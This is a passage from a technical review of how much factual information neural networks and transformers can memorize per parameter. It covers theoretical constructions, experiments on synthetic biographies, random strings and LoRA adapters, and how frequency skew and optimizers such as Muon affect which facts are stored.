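The trade-off between the number of weights and the bits in each weight is continuous. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network could store a million yes-or-no labels in 62,500 weights of 16 bits or 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits. More precision wouldn't reduce the number of weights further, because a ReLU network with P weights can't fit all labellings of more than about P² points, however precise the weights are.

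The saving also depends on depth. With L layers, the construction needs about N/L parameters, and no ReLU network can do much better. A network with 100 layers could therefore reduce the parameter count by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors, but a single MLP layer saves almost nothing.

In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved a similar result for transformers that read a sequence and predict one label. A feed-forward network turns each token into a number, and a single attention layer averages these numbers to identify the sequence. A second feed-forward network then looks up the label by bit extraction. Sequence length hardly affects the parameter count, and the transformer again needs about √N parameters with about √N bits each. They note that this total of about N bits is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and that adding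 an embedding layer makes the parameter count depend on vocabulary size.

One-layer transformers that must reproduce a whole probability distribution over the next token don't get this saving. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) found in *Next-token prediction capacity* that these transformers need on the order of one parameter for every combination of context and vocabulary token.

It is unclear whether training could produce a bit-extraction network, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can memorize N facts with far fewer than N parameters. Later work hasn't removed the need for precise weights. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) reuses the construction for networks that must tolerate small input errors, and their weights also need up to about √N bits.

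### Storing the answers in the embeddings

The MLP constructions in the previous section take the embeddings as given. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead let the embeddings depend on the facts. They consider S subjects and R relations, giving N = SR facts, and all relations share the same S possible answers.

A one-layer transformer can provably recall every fact with d = 6R log S + 1. Each subject's embedding has one block per relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. For example, Alice's embedding would contain the code for Paris in its birthplace block and the code for Rome in its workplace block. For a query about Alice's birthplace, the MLP uses the relation's embedding to set all the other blocks to zero, which leaves the code for Paris. The MLP can be small, with a width on the order of R log S, because it only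 selects a block and doesn't store any facts.

The embedding table, however, now has 6 log S numbers for every fact. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to when the MLP stores the facts. In their view, the benefit is speed, because looking up a row of a table takes less computation than multiplying by a large matrix.

Training produced solutions of this kind. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the model recalled all 65,536 facts at d = 128. When the input embeddings were frozen at random values, it needed d = 512. The facts contain about 690,000 bits. At d = 128, that is over 5 bits per parameter counting only the 131,000 MLP parameters, or about 0.6 bits counting the other million parameters in the input and output embeddings as well. At d = 64, where accuracy was already 99%, the rate with embeddings included is about 1.2 bits per parameter.

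Ravfogel and colleagues also varied S from 128 to 32,768 with 8 relations and searched for the smallest d that gave 95% accuracy. With trained embeddings, this d grew linearly with log S. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly as S when the MLP's width was fixed at 64, and as √S when the width was 4d. Both results with frozen embeddings fit the earlier rule that md must grow with the number of facts.

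To test whether the MLP contained the facts, they first fitted, for each relation, a linear map from the subject's embedding to the answer's vector. These maps worked almost perfectly on subjects left out of the fitting. The researchers then drew new random facts, calculated new subject embeddings that the same maps would send to the new answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. Models trained with frozen embeddings stayed near chance in the same test, as one would expect if their other weights stored the old facts.

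The errors of undersized models also fit this account. At d = 48, the model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were the same subject's answer to a different relation. With frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind.

The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps to the models' internal vectors at the last token of a subject's name. On Wikipedia facts that three models could already recall, the maps ranked the correct answer's first token highest in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers and was lower at the input embeddings. This suggests that much of the information comes from the layers rather than the embedding table.

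### A width that grows with the logarithm of N

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a dataset. Each fact was a random triple of a subject, a relation and an object. The datasets had 3 relations and 15 to 16,640 entities, with one token per entity, which gave 45 to 49,920 facts. The researchers tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

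The minimum width rose from about 3 to 19. The width closely followed d = 2.76 log(N + 81) − 10.1, and statistical tests rejected a straight line and a power law. At the largest size, the attention and MLP layers had 4,617 parameters for 49,920 facts.

Each of those facts carries about 14 bits, for a total of 700,000. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters can record only 148,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the embedding table. The table has one row per entity and therefore grows with the dataset:

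| Facts N | Minimum width d | Attention and MLP parameters | Embedding parameters | Bits per parameter without the table | Bits per parameter with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 180 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 1,110 | 2,370 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,800 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 4,620 | 316,000 | 151.6 | 2.2 |

The dataset grows eightfold, from 6,240 to 49,920 facts, while the total number of parameters grows almost tenfold. The result is therefore consistent with linear scaling between information and parameters, and it shows that the storage can move into the embeddings.

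This also explains the logarithm. With 3 relations, an entity's row must hold 3 answers of log2 n bits each, where n is the number of entities. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes 1.5 log2 n parameters, or about 21 for 16,640 entities, close to the measured 19.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept N at 9,216 and used fewer entities with more relations, which shrank the table. Recalculating the totals from their widths gives:

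| Entities | Relations | Minimum width d | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 99% | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15 | 94% | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 56% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 26% | 1.8 |

As the table shrinks, the attention and MLP layers have to take over the storage, and the width increases more than sevenfold. The overall rate stays close to 2 bits per parameter.

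The same calculation helps explain their result on depth. At d = 8, going from 1 layer to 16 raised the largest dataset the model could memorize from 730 facts to 4,850, a less than proportional increase. But larger datasets had more entities, so each answer carried more bits. At every depth, the models stored 1.9 to 2.4 bits per parameter, counting all parameters. Basareh and colleagues add that the deeper models might have memorized more with longer training.

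They report that the total rate in the width experiment seems to level off near 2 bits per parameter, as in earlier work. They still conclude that language models may have substantially greater capacity than earlier estimates indicate, and they attribute the linear scaling in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning. Tuning did matter in their experiments, where the minimum width grew roughly as N^0.75 when they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size. Better tuning can therefore bring a model closer to its capacity, but the rate they reached doesn't support a higher limit than earlier work found.

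The range of the experiments is also narrow. A power law fits acceptably up to 6,240 facts, so the case for a logarithm depends on the three largest datasets. A second architecture, OLMo-3, needed smaller widths, but its tests stopped at 6,240 facts, too few to distinguish the two curves.

Basareh and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic scaling would hold with an embedding table of fixed size. The counting bound implies that it can't hold indefinitely. If the vocabulary is fixed, additional facts must eventually go into the attention and MLP layers, whose parameter count grows as d². So d must grow at least as fast as √N if the number of layers and the bits per parameter are also fixed. Real language models have this constraint because they write most names using several tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

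### Why does training put facts in the embeddings?

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast associative memory with geometric memory, where the positions of the embeddings encode the facts. In the simplest geometric memory, the score for a pair of items is the dot product of their embeddings, with no matrix W in between. They found evidence against one obvious explanation for why models memorize geometrically, a shortage of space elsewhere.

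In one experiment, models were trained to memorize which nodes of a graph are neighbours. The graph consisted of many separate paths leading out from one central node. Although the training data contained only neighbouring pairs, the learned embeddings of the first and last nodes on a path were closer to each other than to those of nodes on other paths.

The models didn't need this arrangement to fit the data. On small graphs, the same architectures could memorize all the links with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer. Associative memory also formed faster, after 2 steps of gradient descent compared with about 100 for geometric memory. The geometric solution isn't more compact for these graphs either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that a lookup table needs space proportional to the number of links, while the embeddings need d numbers per node, and a graph made of separate paths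 has about as many links as nodes.

In a simplified two-layer model, they attribute the geometry to training's tendency to emphasise the directions that describe the graph's large-scale structure. They leave open why full transformers develop it.

They also suggest that studying capacity geometrically could give very different estimates. That is plausible for facts with a strong pattern. If 1,000 people form two groups of 500 and everyone knows everyone in their own group, one bit per person specifies about 250,000 links. Random links have no such pattern, so storing them takes as many bits in the embeddings as in a matrix.

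## How many bits per parameter do trained language models store?

The rate of 2 bits per parameter in the earlier examples comes from experiments on invented facts. Real facts are hard to use because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge Wikipedia contains or how often each fact occurred in a model's training data. When researchers generate the facts at random, they can calculate how many bits the facts contain and choose how often each one appears in training.

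### One biography in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied Communications at MIT and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. A program picked each attribute at random from a fixed list, with every entry equally likely. The exception is each person's work city, which is determined by the employer and so adds no information.

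| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

It therefore takes 47.6 bits to specify one person's attributes. The model's loss shows how many of these bits it has stored. The loss on an answer is −log2 of the probability the model assigns to it. A model with no information about Anya can at best spread its probability evenly over all the options, which gives a loss of 47.6 bits. Suppose a trained model assigns probability 1 to all of her attributes except her university, which gets 1/4, and her employer, which gets 1/2. Its loss is 2 + 1 = 3 bits, so it has stored 44.6 of the 47.6. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the loss on words that state an answer, and ignore phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance",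 which aren't specific to Anya.

The names carry information too. The program chose them from 160 million possibilities, so a model that has no information about which names occur has a loss of log2 160,000,000 ≈ 27.3 bits per name. If the dataset contains one million people and the model generates only their names, all equally often, the loss is log2 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. The model has then stored 7.3 bits per person about which names exist. The full measure is

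bits per parameter = N × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − answer loss)] / P

where N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters and the losses are averages per person. A model that has learned one million people perfectly has stored 54.9 bits about each, or about 55 million bits in total.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, a model's weights must contain at least this much information to reach the measured loss. The proof averages over random datasets because a programmer could build any single dataset into the architecture, so the weights wouldn't need to store it.

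### Two bits after 1,000 exposures, one after 100

The main experiments used a slightly modernised GPT-2, with sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact occurred 1,000 times during training (1,000 exposures), the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Every model whose dataset required at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned it almost perfectly. Storing one million biographies therefore takes about 24 to 31 million parameters.

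The rate hardly depended on whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, although it was slightly lower for models with a single layer. It also stayed at 2 or above on a second dataset, where Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes per person from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000.

After only 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Differences between architectures, which barely matter after long training, then become visible:

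| Change to the model | Effect after 1,000 exposures | Effect after 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA or Mistral design, with gated MLPs | almost none | 1.3 times lower |
| MLPs shrunk by a factor of four | none | negligible |
| All MLPs removed | almost none | more than 1.5 times lower |
| Each MLP replaced by 32 small experts | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

A model without MLP layers stores fewer facts in total because it is smaller, but its attention layers and embeddings reach the same 2 bits per parameter. The rate therefore isn't specific to MLP layers, which agrees with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention can hold the facts. When the researchers changed LLaMA's components back to GPT-2's one at a time, they found that the gated MLP caused most of the difference at 100 exposures. Dugan and colleagues found almost no difference once training had succeeded, so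 gating seems to slow learning without lowering the limit.

The last row covers mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. The tested models used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. But the number of bits stored per parameter, counting all parameters, fell by a factor of only 1.3, so the models still stored facts in nearly all of their parameters.

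Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter leaves out the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduces the smallest GPT-2 from 124 million to 88 million parameters. Counting the full embedding table would lower the figure for that model to 1.4. They also predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This comparison assumes that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they believe but didn't measure.

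### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. No string helps to predict another, so if a model's total loss on a string is below 704 bits, the difference must be information the model has stored about that string.

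As the number of strings grew, the total stored information rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers. The largest model listed has 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits at 16-bit precision, equal to the information in about 36,000 complete strings.

The paper's headline figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from capacity measurements on models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The paper also mentions a range of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but it used the larger models to test a prediction about membership inference, which is telling from the loss whether a given text was in the training data.

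A model's loss on ordinary text can fall because it has stored a passage or because it has learned English. Morris and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing each model with a reference model trained on far more text. As the dataset grew, the models stored more information about individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. They then stored less and began to do better on new text. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore a ceiling on memorization, and a model trained on trillions of words will use much of its capacity for patterns that many passages share.

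### The same measurement on adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the model's matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only the thin ones. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained such adapters on random strings of the same kind. For a small model with 2.2 million parameters, they found:

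| What training changes | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapters of rank 16 on all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapters of rank 5 on MLP matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapters of rank 3 on all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapters of rank 1 on all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapters of rank 8 on attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |

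The first row is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues measured. The other rows show that capacity doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on MLPs stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a real language model, MLP adapters stored more than four times as much (2.27 versus 0.53). One reason may be that an MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

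Tan and colleagues also attached the rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained network after the same amount of training, because the random network's output layer produced scores too small to make any token more than about 2% likely. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the scores raised the rate to 3.23 bits, compared with 2.96 for the pretrained network with the same addition. An adapter can therefore store arbitrary strings without useful features from the underlying network.

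### Why facts and strings give different rates

Overhead doesn't seem to explain the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and the lists of universities and employers, none of which counts towards its score. But this overhead stays the same size however many people the dataset contains, so it should become negligible in a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. The rate would then climb with model size, and it doesn't. The models of Basareh and colleagues also stored only about 2.2 bits per parameter from bare triples, which contain no sentences.

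Longer training doesn't explain the difference either. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, which meant tens of thousands of exposures per string when the dataset was near the models' capacity. But the fully trained model of Tan and colleagues already stored 3.04 bits per parameter after fewer than 350 exposures per string. For triples, storage stayed near 2.2 bits per parameter even after far longer training. However, Basareh and colleagues required every fact to be correct, and their models might store more bits in total if some errors were allowed.

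One remaining difference is how the model has to retrieve the information. In the biography task, it must find a birth date from a name, however the surrounding sentence is worded, and nearly half a million pairs of keys and answers may share a width of a few hundred numbers. In a random string, any part of the preceding text can serve as the cue for the next token. The scoring also differs. Tan and colleagues count a string as zero if the model does worse on it than chance, whereas a confident wrong answer lowers the total in the biography formula. None of the experiments separates these effects.

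The rate is 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model can look up by name and 3.6 for arbitrary text in the format that suits the model best. The 2-bit rate is the relevant one for estimating how many facts fit into a model.

### Comparison with the theory and with the size of a weight

The best linear memory with fixed random embeddings stores 0.72 bits per weight, or about 1.07 at d = 1,000 with the conjectured correction. Top-1 retrieval counts a fact only if the correct answer ranks first, whereas a loss also reflects partial information. For example, at d = 1,000, a matrix that narrows the answer for each of 123,000 facts to about 470 candidates stores 8 bits per fact, or about 1 bit per weight.

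Trained transformers store at least twice as much per parameter as the theory's single matrix, even though their parameter count includes the embeddings and the theory's doesn't. They have the advantage that training can adapt the embeddings to the facts, as in the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, and that their layers are nonlinear and work together. Cover's perceptron also stores 2 bits per weight, but nobody has derived the transformer's rate from that result. The theory explains why capacity should grow in proportion to the number of weights, but not why the constant is 2 bits per parameter for facts or 3.6 for strings.

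These rates are low compared with the space a weight occupies. A 16-bit weight holds 2 bits of facts, an eighth of its size. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained models to 8 bits and lost practically nothing, so at least half of each weight's original bits were unnecessary. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the rate to 0.7 bits per parameter. However, they rounded only after training, and they suggest that training with 4-bit weights from the start might do better, so 4-bit weights may still be able to hold 2 bits of facts. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 bits increased measured capacity by only 9%. The networks with √N parameters in the previous section would need all of those extra bits, but ordinary training evidently leaves most of them unused.

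### When the rate changes

The theory leads us to expect a roughly constant ratio when only model size varies. The experiments all use independent, equally frequent facts, a tuned learning rate, and either the Adam optimizer or its close relative AdamW. They provide no evidence about what other optimizers would achieve.

Training length has the clearest effect. Tan and colleagues measured 14 to 34% fewer bits per parameter when they stopped training at 16,000 steps instead of 256,000. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on 8 million strings, with only about 256 passes over each, it stored little more than half as much as it did with smaller datasets.

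Training length also affects an estimate by Xingyu Lu and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models on triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found that the number of memorized facts grew roughly in proportion to model size, and estimated that storing all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. As Basareh and colleagues point out, these measurements used 50 to 200 passes over the data, although Lu and colleagues found improvement up to about 1,000 passes. If longer training doubles capacity for these triples as it did for the biographies, half as many parameters would be enough.

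Irrelevant data can do more damage than short training. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven eighths of the training text from the biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored about 20 times less than without the other biographies. The losses shrank with further training:

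| Training on useful facts | Stored bits compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|
| 100 exposures | 20 times lower |
| 300 exposures | 3 times lower |
| 600 exposures | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 exposures | 1.3 times lower |

The junk slowed the model's learning of everything else. It can't have filled the model's memory, because the model learned almost nothing from it. Even after 1,000 exposures, the model held only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with 2 without junk. When the other seven eighths of the training data repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people instead of junk, the model lost none of its capacity for the useful facts.

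The researchers removed much of the problem by putting a special token in front of every useful biography, just as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". The loss at 100 exposures then fell from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures the model matched the result for 100 exposures without junk. The model could learn which source was valuable without being told, because text after the token kept repeating the same people.

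The wording of the training data has a small effect on how many bits a model stores but a large effect on whether it can use them to answer questions. Models that saw each biography in one fixed wording stored slightly less than 2 bits per parameter. According to earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, such models can complete the original text but answer almost no questions about it. Models trained on varied wordings and then fine-tuned on questions about half the people answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the biographies. Only models at the storage limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of 1.2.

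The learning rate matters mostly when training is short or the setting is difficult. For the biographies, it made little difference after 1,000 exposures but needed careful tuning at 100. For the attention adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, tripling the learning rate reduced the stored information from 0.53 bits per parameter to zero.

The training objective also determines how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit numbers in the training examples for a task. An adapter trained on the written answers stored 92% of the information in these numbers. An identical adapter trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model's own correct attempts, stored none of it, because the model rarely produced a hidden number by chance and so was rarely rewarded for one.

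### Guessing a model's size from the facts it can recall

If a model's size limits how many facts it can store, the number of facts it can recall should indicate its size. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate them from how many facts the models could recall. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction.

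The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest ask, for example, for the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li removed 89 flawed questions, most of them about people or places with shared names, and scored each model by its average accuracy over the seven levels. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. Li's fit gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

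To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but 14% of the predictions were off by more than a factor of 3. The method predicted about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

The paper uses the capacity results to motivate its method, but its estimates don't rely on any number of bits per parameter. A founding year carries about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers contain about 13,000 bits, which 6,300 parameters could store at the usual rate. The questions indicate a model's size only as a sample of all the facts in the training text, and only if the closed models learned from similar text for a similar time as the open ones. This assumption matters because, in the biography experiments, more exposures or less junk can multiply the number of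 facts stored by a model of the same size.

Behaviour unrelated to storage also shifts the estimates. A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus models without extended reasoning, the estimate falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on the fitted line would make the same model look 12 times larger.

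None of the estimates is a guaranteed minimum, although Li describes those for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Refusals lower an estimate, but differences in training can raise it, as with the sevenfold overestimate for Nemotron-70B.

The way Li chose the questions also builds some of the relationship between size and score into the test. Li sorted the questions by how six models of increasing size answered them, and dropped those that a larger model got wrong and a smaller one got right. Five of the six models are among the 93 used to fit the line, and leaving one of them out of the fit doesn't undo its influence on the questions. Above 1 trillion parameters, the line depends on only two models, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of the larger one.

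An earlier version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion. *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code didn't calculate the scores as the paper described, and that the results depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then dropped the penalty and revised the estimates to 4.7 and 1.6 trillion. The fit to the open models is almost equally good for a wide range of penalties, but individual estimates change by a factor of 2 to 3, so we can't use the quality of the fit to tell which penalty gives the right size for a closed model.

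The results for open models are more informative because their sizes are public. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for the number active for each token. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which such models stored facts in nearly all their parameters.

Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer models recall more facts at the same size. According to one published estimate, the model size needed for a given performance on reasoning tests halves every three and a half months. For obscure facts, scores at a fixed size rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out progress as fast as in reasoning, but not slower gains. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval,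 a model could recall as much as a model 1.8 times its size released a year earlier.

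## Which facts does a full memory keep when some are rarer than others?

The rate of 2 bits per parameter comes from facts that all occurred equally often. In real text, a few facts turn up constantly and most turn up hardly ever. Word counts follow a similar pattern known as Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank, and theorists usually assume the same for facts. The i-th most frequent fact then accounts for a share

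p(i) = C i^(−α)

of all queries, where C makes the shares add up to 1. A larger exponent α concentrates the queries on fewer facts.

If a memory keeps only the K most frequent facts, it misses a share of queries equal to the sum of p(i) over all i above K. For α above 1, this is approximately

missed share ≈ C K^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

With α = 1.5, C is 0.383 and the missed share is about 0.77/√K. A memory with 10,000 facts misses about 0.77% of queries, even if millions of other facts exist. Halving that share requires storing four times as many facts, or 32 times as many if α = 1.2.

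| Facts kept | Missed, α = 1.2 | Missed, α = 1.5 | Missed, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% | 0.08% | 0.00006% |

### Weighting facts by frequency wastes the matrix

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, studied how close an outer-product memory can come to keeping the most frequent facts. In their model, each fact has a weight q(i), so the matrix is

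W = q(1)u₁e₁ᵀ + q(2)u₂e₂ᵀ + …

The embeddings are random, and many keys map to each of the M answers. The training data are T random draws from the Zipf distribution. The error is the fraction of queries for which a wrong answer scores highest.

Fact i adds about its weight, q(i), to the score of its correct answer. The facts that share a wrong answer add noise of about √(Q/d) to that answer's score, where Q is the sum of their squared weights. Fact i is therefore recoverable, up to logarithmic factors, if d q(i)² is larger than Q for every wrong answer.

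An obvious choice is to weight each fact by its frequency, so that q(i) = p(i). The most frequent fact alone then makes Q at least p(1)², so the memory keeps a fact only if its frequency is above roughly p(1)/√d. Only the first d^(1/(2α)) facts are that frequent. With α = 2 and d = 1,000, the memory keeps five or six facts and misses about a tenth of all queries.

Giving the most frequent facts equal weight and leaving out the rest works much better. Cabannes and colleagues prove that a memory can store on the order of d facts this way, up to a logarithmic factor. In the same example, storing d/8 = 125 facts reduces the missed share to about 0.5%. The error falls as d^(−(α−1)) with this cutoff, compared with d^(−(α−1)/(2α)) with frequency weighting. In simulations with 100 facts, 5 answers and α = 2, the measured errors followed both predictions. Storing all 100 facts with equal weight worked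 well when d was above 100 but failed badly when d was below 100.

Cabannes and colleagues also prove that no choice of weights can make the error fall faster than d^(−(α−1)) for every assignment of answers to keys. However, this limit applies when one answer covers a fixed share of the queries, and Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the model has only a few possible answers. If each fact has its own answer, the capacity is of order d² instead of d, and the error can fall as d^(−2(α−1)), up to logarithms. At d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, the best matrix for such facts stores about 46,500 of them and misses 0.36% of queries, while a matrix that stores 125 misses 6.8%.

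A memory can also lack a fact because the training data never contained it. After T draws, the learner has seen most facts with a frequency above 1/T, which means roughly the first T^(1/α). Even a memory of unlimited size therefore misses a share of about T^(−(1−1/α)). For the best cutoff, the two errors add up:

error ≈ T^(−(1−1/α)) + d^(−(α−1))

With α = 2, this is 1/√T + 1/d, ignoring constants. A matrix with d = 100 gains little from more than about 10,000 examples, because its size is then the main limit. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) extends the law to training data that omit every fact beyond some rank, as text generated by another model may. The error then levels off, because neither more data of that kind nor a wider matrix can supply the missing facts.

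### What the optimizer does to rare facts

In a trained network, these weights result from the optimizer's updates, and the first update uses the poor frequency weighting. When W is zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss over all the data is approximately the sum of p(i)uᵢeᵢᵀ, so one large step of gradient descent produces the frequency-weighted memory.

Later updates even out the weights, because a fact contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gives its answer. A fact that the model already predicts confidently hardly grows any further. Cabannes and colleagues approximate the effect of one exposure, when d is large enough for the facts not to interfere, by

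q → q + γ/(1 + e^q/M)

where γ is the learning rate. With γ = 1 and 5 answers, a fact seen 100 times ends up with only about seven times the weight of a fact seen once.

Their experiments with 100 facts support this account. For a fixed amount of data, many updates on small batches gave lower error than a few updates on large ones, and higher learning rates helped. But at a high rate, storing a new fact can overwrite old ones when d is small, so they recommend lowering the rate later in training. On large batches, the Adam optimizer did better than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). However, they had switched off Adam's averaging over past gradients, so its updates used only the sign of each gradient entry. The result shows that rescaling the gradient helps rare facts, but it is weaker evidence about Adam as people normally use it.

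Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, rescales the gradient more thoroughly. Any gradient matrix is a sum of up to d perpendicular patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and Muon sets all these strengths to 1. Frequent facts dominate the strongest patterns, while most of the signal from rare facts lies in the weak ones, which this step amplifies.

In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this helps when every fact has its own answer. One SGD step over all the data recovers about d^(1/(2α)) facts, as expected for a frequency-weighted memory. One Muon step recovers about d^(1+1/(2α)), which is d times as many. For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, SGD recovers 10 facts and Muon recovers 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Muon matches Newton's method, which uses the curvature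 of the loss and needs far too much computation for large networks. In simulations with 100,000 facts, the number recovered grew with d at close to the predicted rates.

The advantage requires large batches. A batch of B examples rarely contains facts with a frequency below 1/B, so neither optimizer can learn more than about B^(1/α) facts from it. In the same example, SGD stops benefiting from larger batches at a batch size of around 32, and Muon at around a million.

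Over several steps, the difference shrinks. Kim and colleagues simplify the calculation by removing each fact from the gradient as soon as the matrix has learned it. For α = 1.5, their formulas give:

| Steps | Facts recovered by SGD | Facts recovered by Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^0.33 | d^1.33 |
| 2 | d^0.67 | d^1.56 |
| 3 | d | d^1.70 |
| 4 | d^1.33 | d^1.80 |
| 7 | d^1.80 | d^1.94 |

SGD stays three steps behind Muon, and both approach the d² limit. In this model, the optimizer therefore affects how soon the matrix learns rare facts, but not how many it can hold. The simplified model probably overstates SGD's performance, because SGD can only keep up this pace if its learning rate grows with the rarity of the next facts, roughly as rank to the power α. At α = 1.5, reaching the 10,000th fact would take a rate about a million times higher than the first fact needs, and such large steps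 could make training unstable in a real network. Muon can use a constant rate. Kim and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for the exact Muon updates, but do not prove it.

Their theory also assumes that embeddings spread evenly in all directions. When they stretched the embeddings, Muon fell behind Newton's method. Real token embeddings are uneven too, so Muon's advantage in language models may be smaller than the formulas suggest.

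Language models usually train with Adam, so the more practical comparison is between Adam and Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that language models learn rare associations better with Muon. This advantage may also depend on the length of training. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which Muon and similar optimizers beat AdamW by a smaller margin in longer runs than in short ones.

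### Competition from other text

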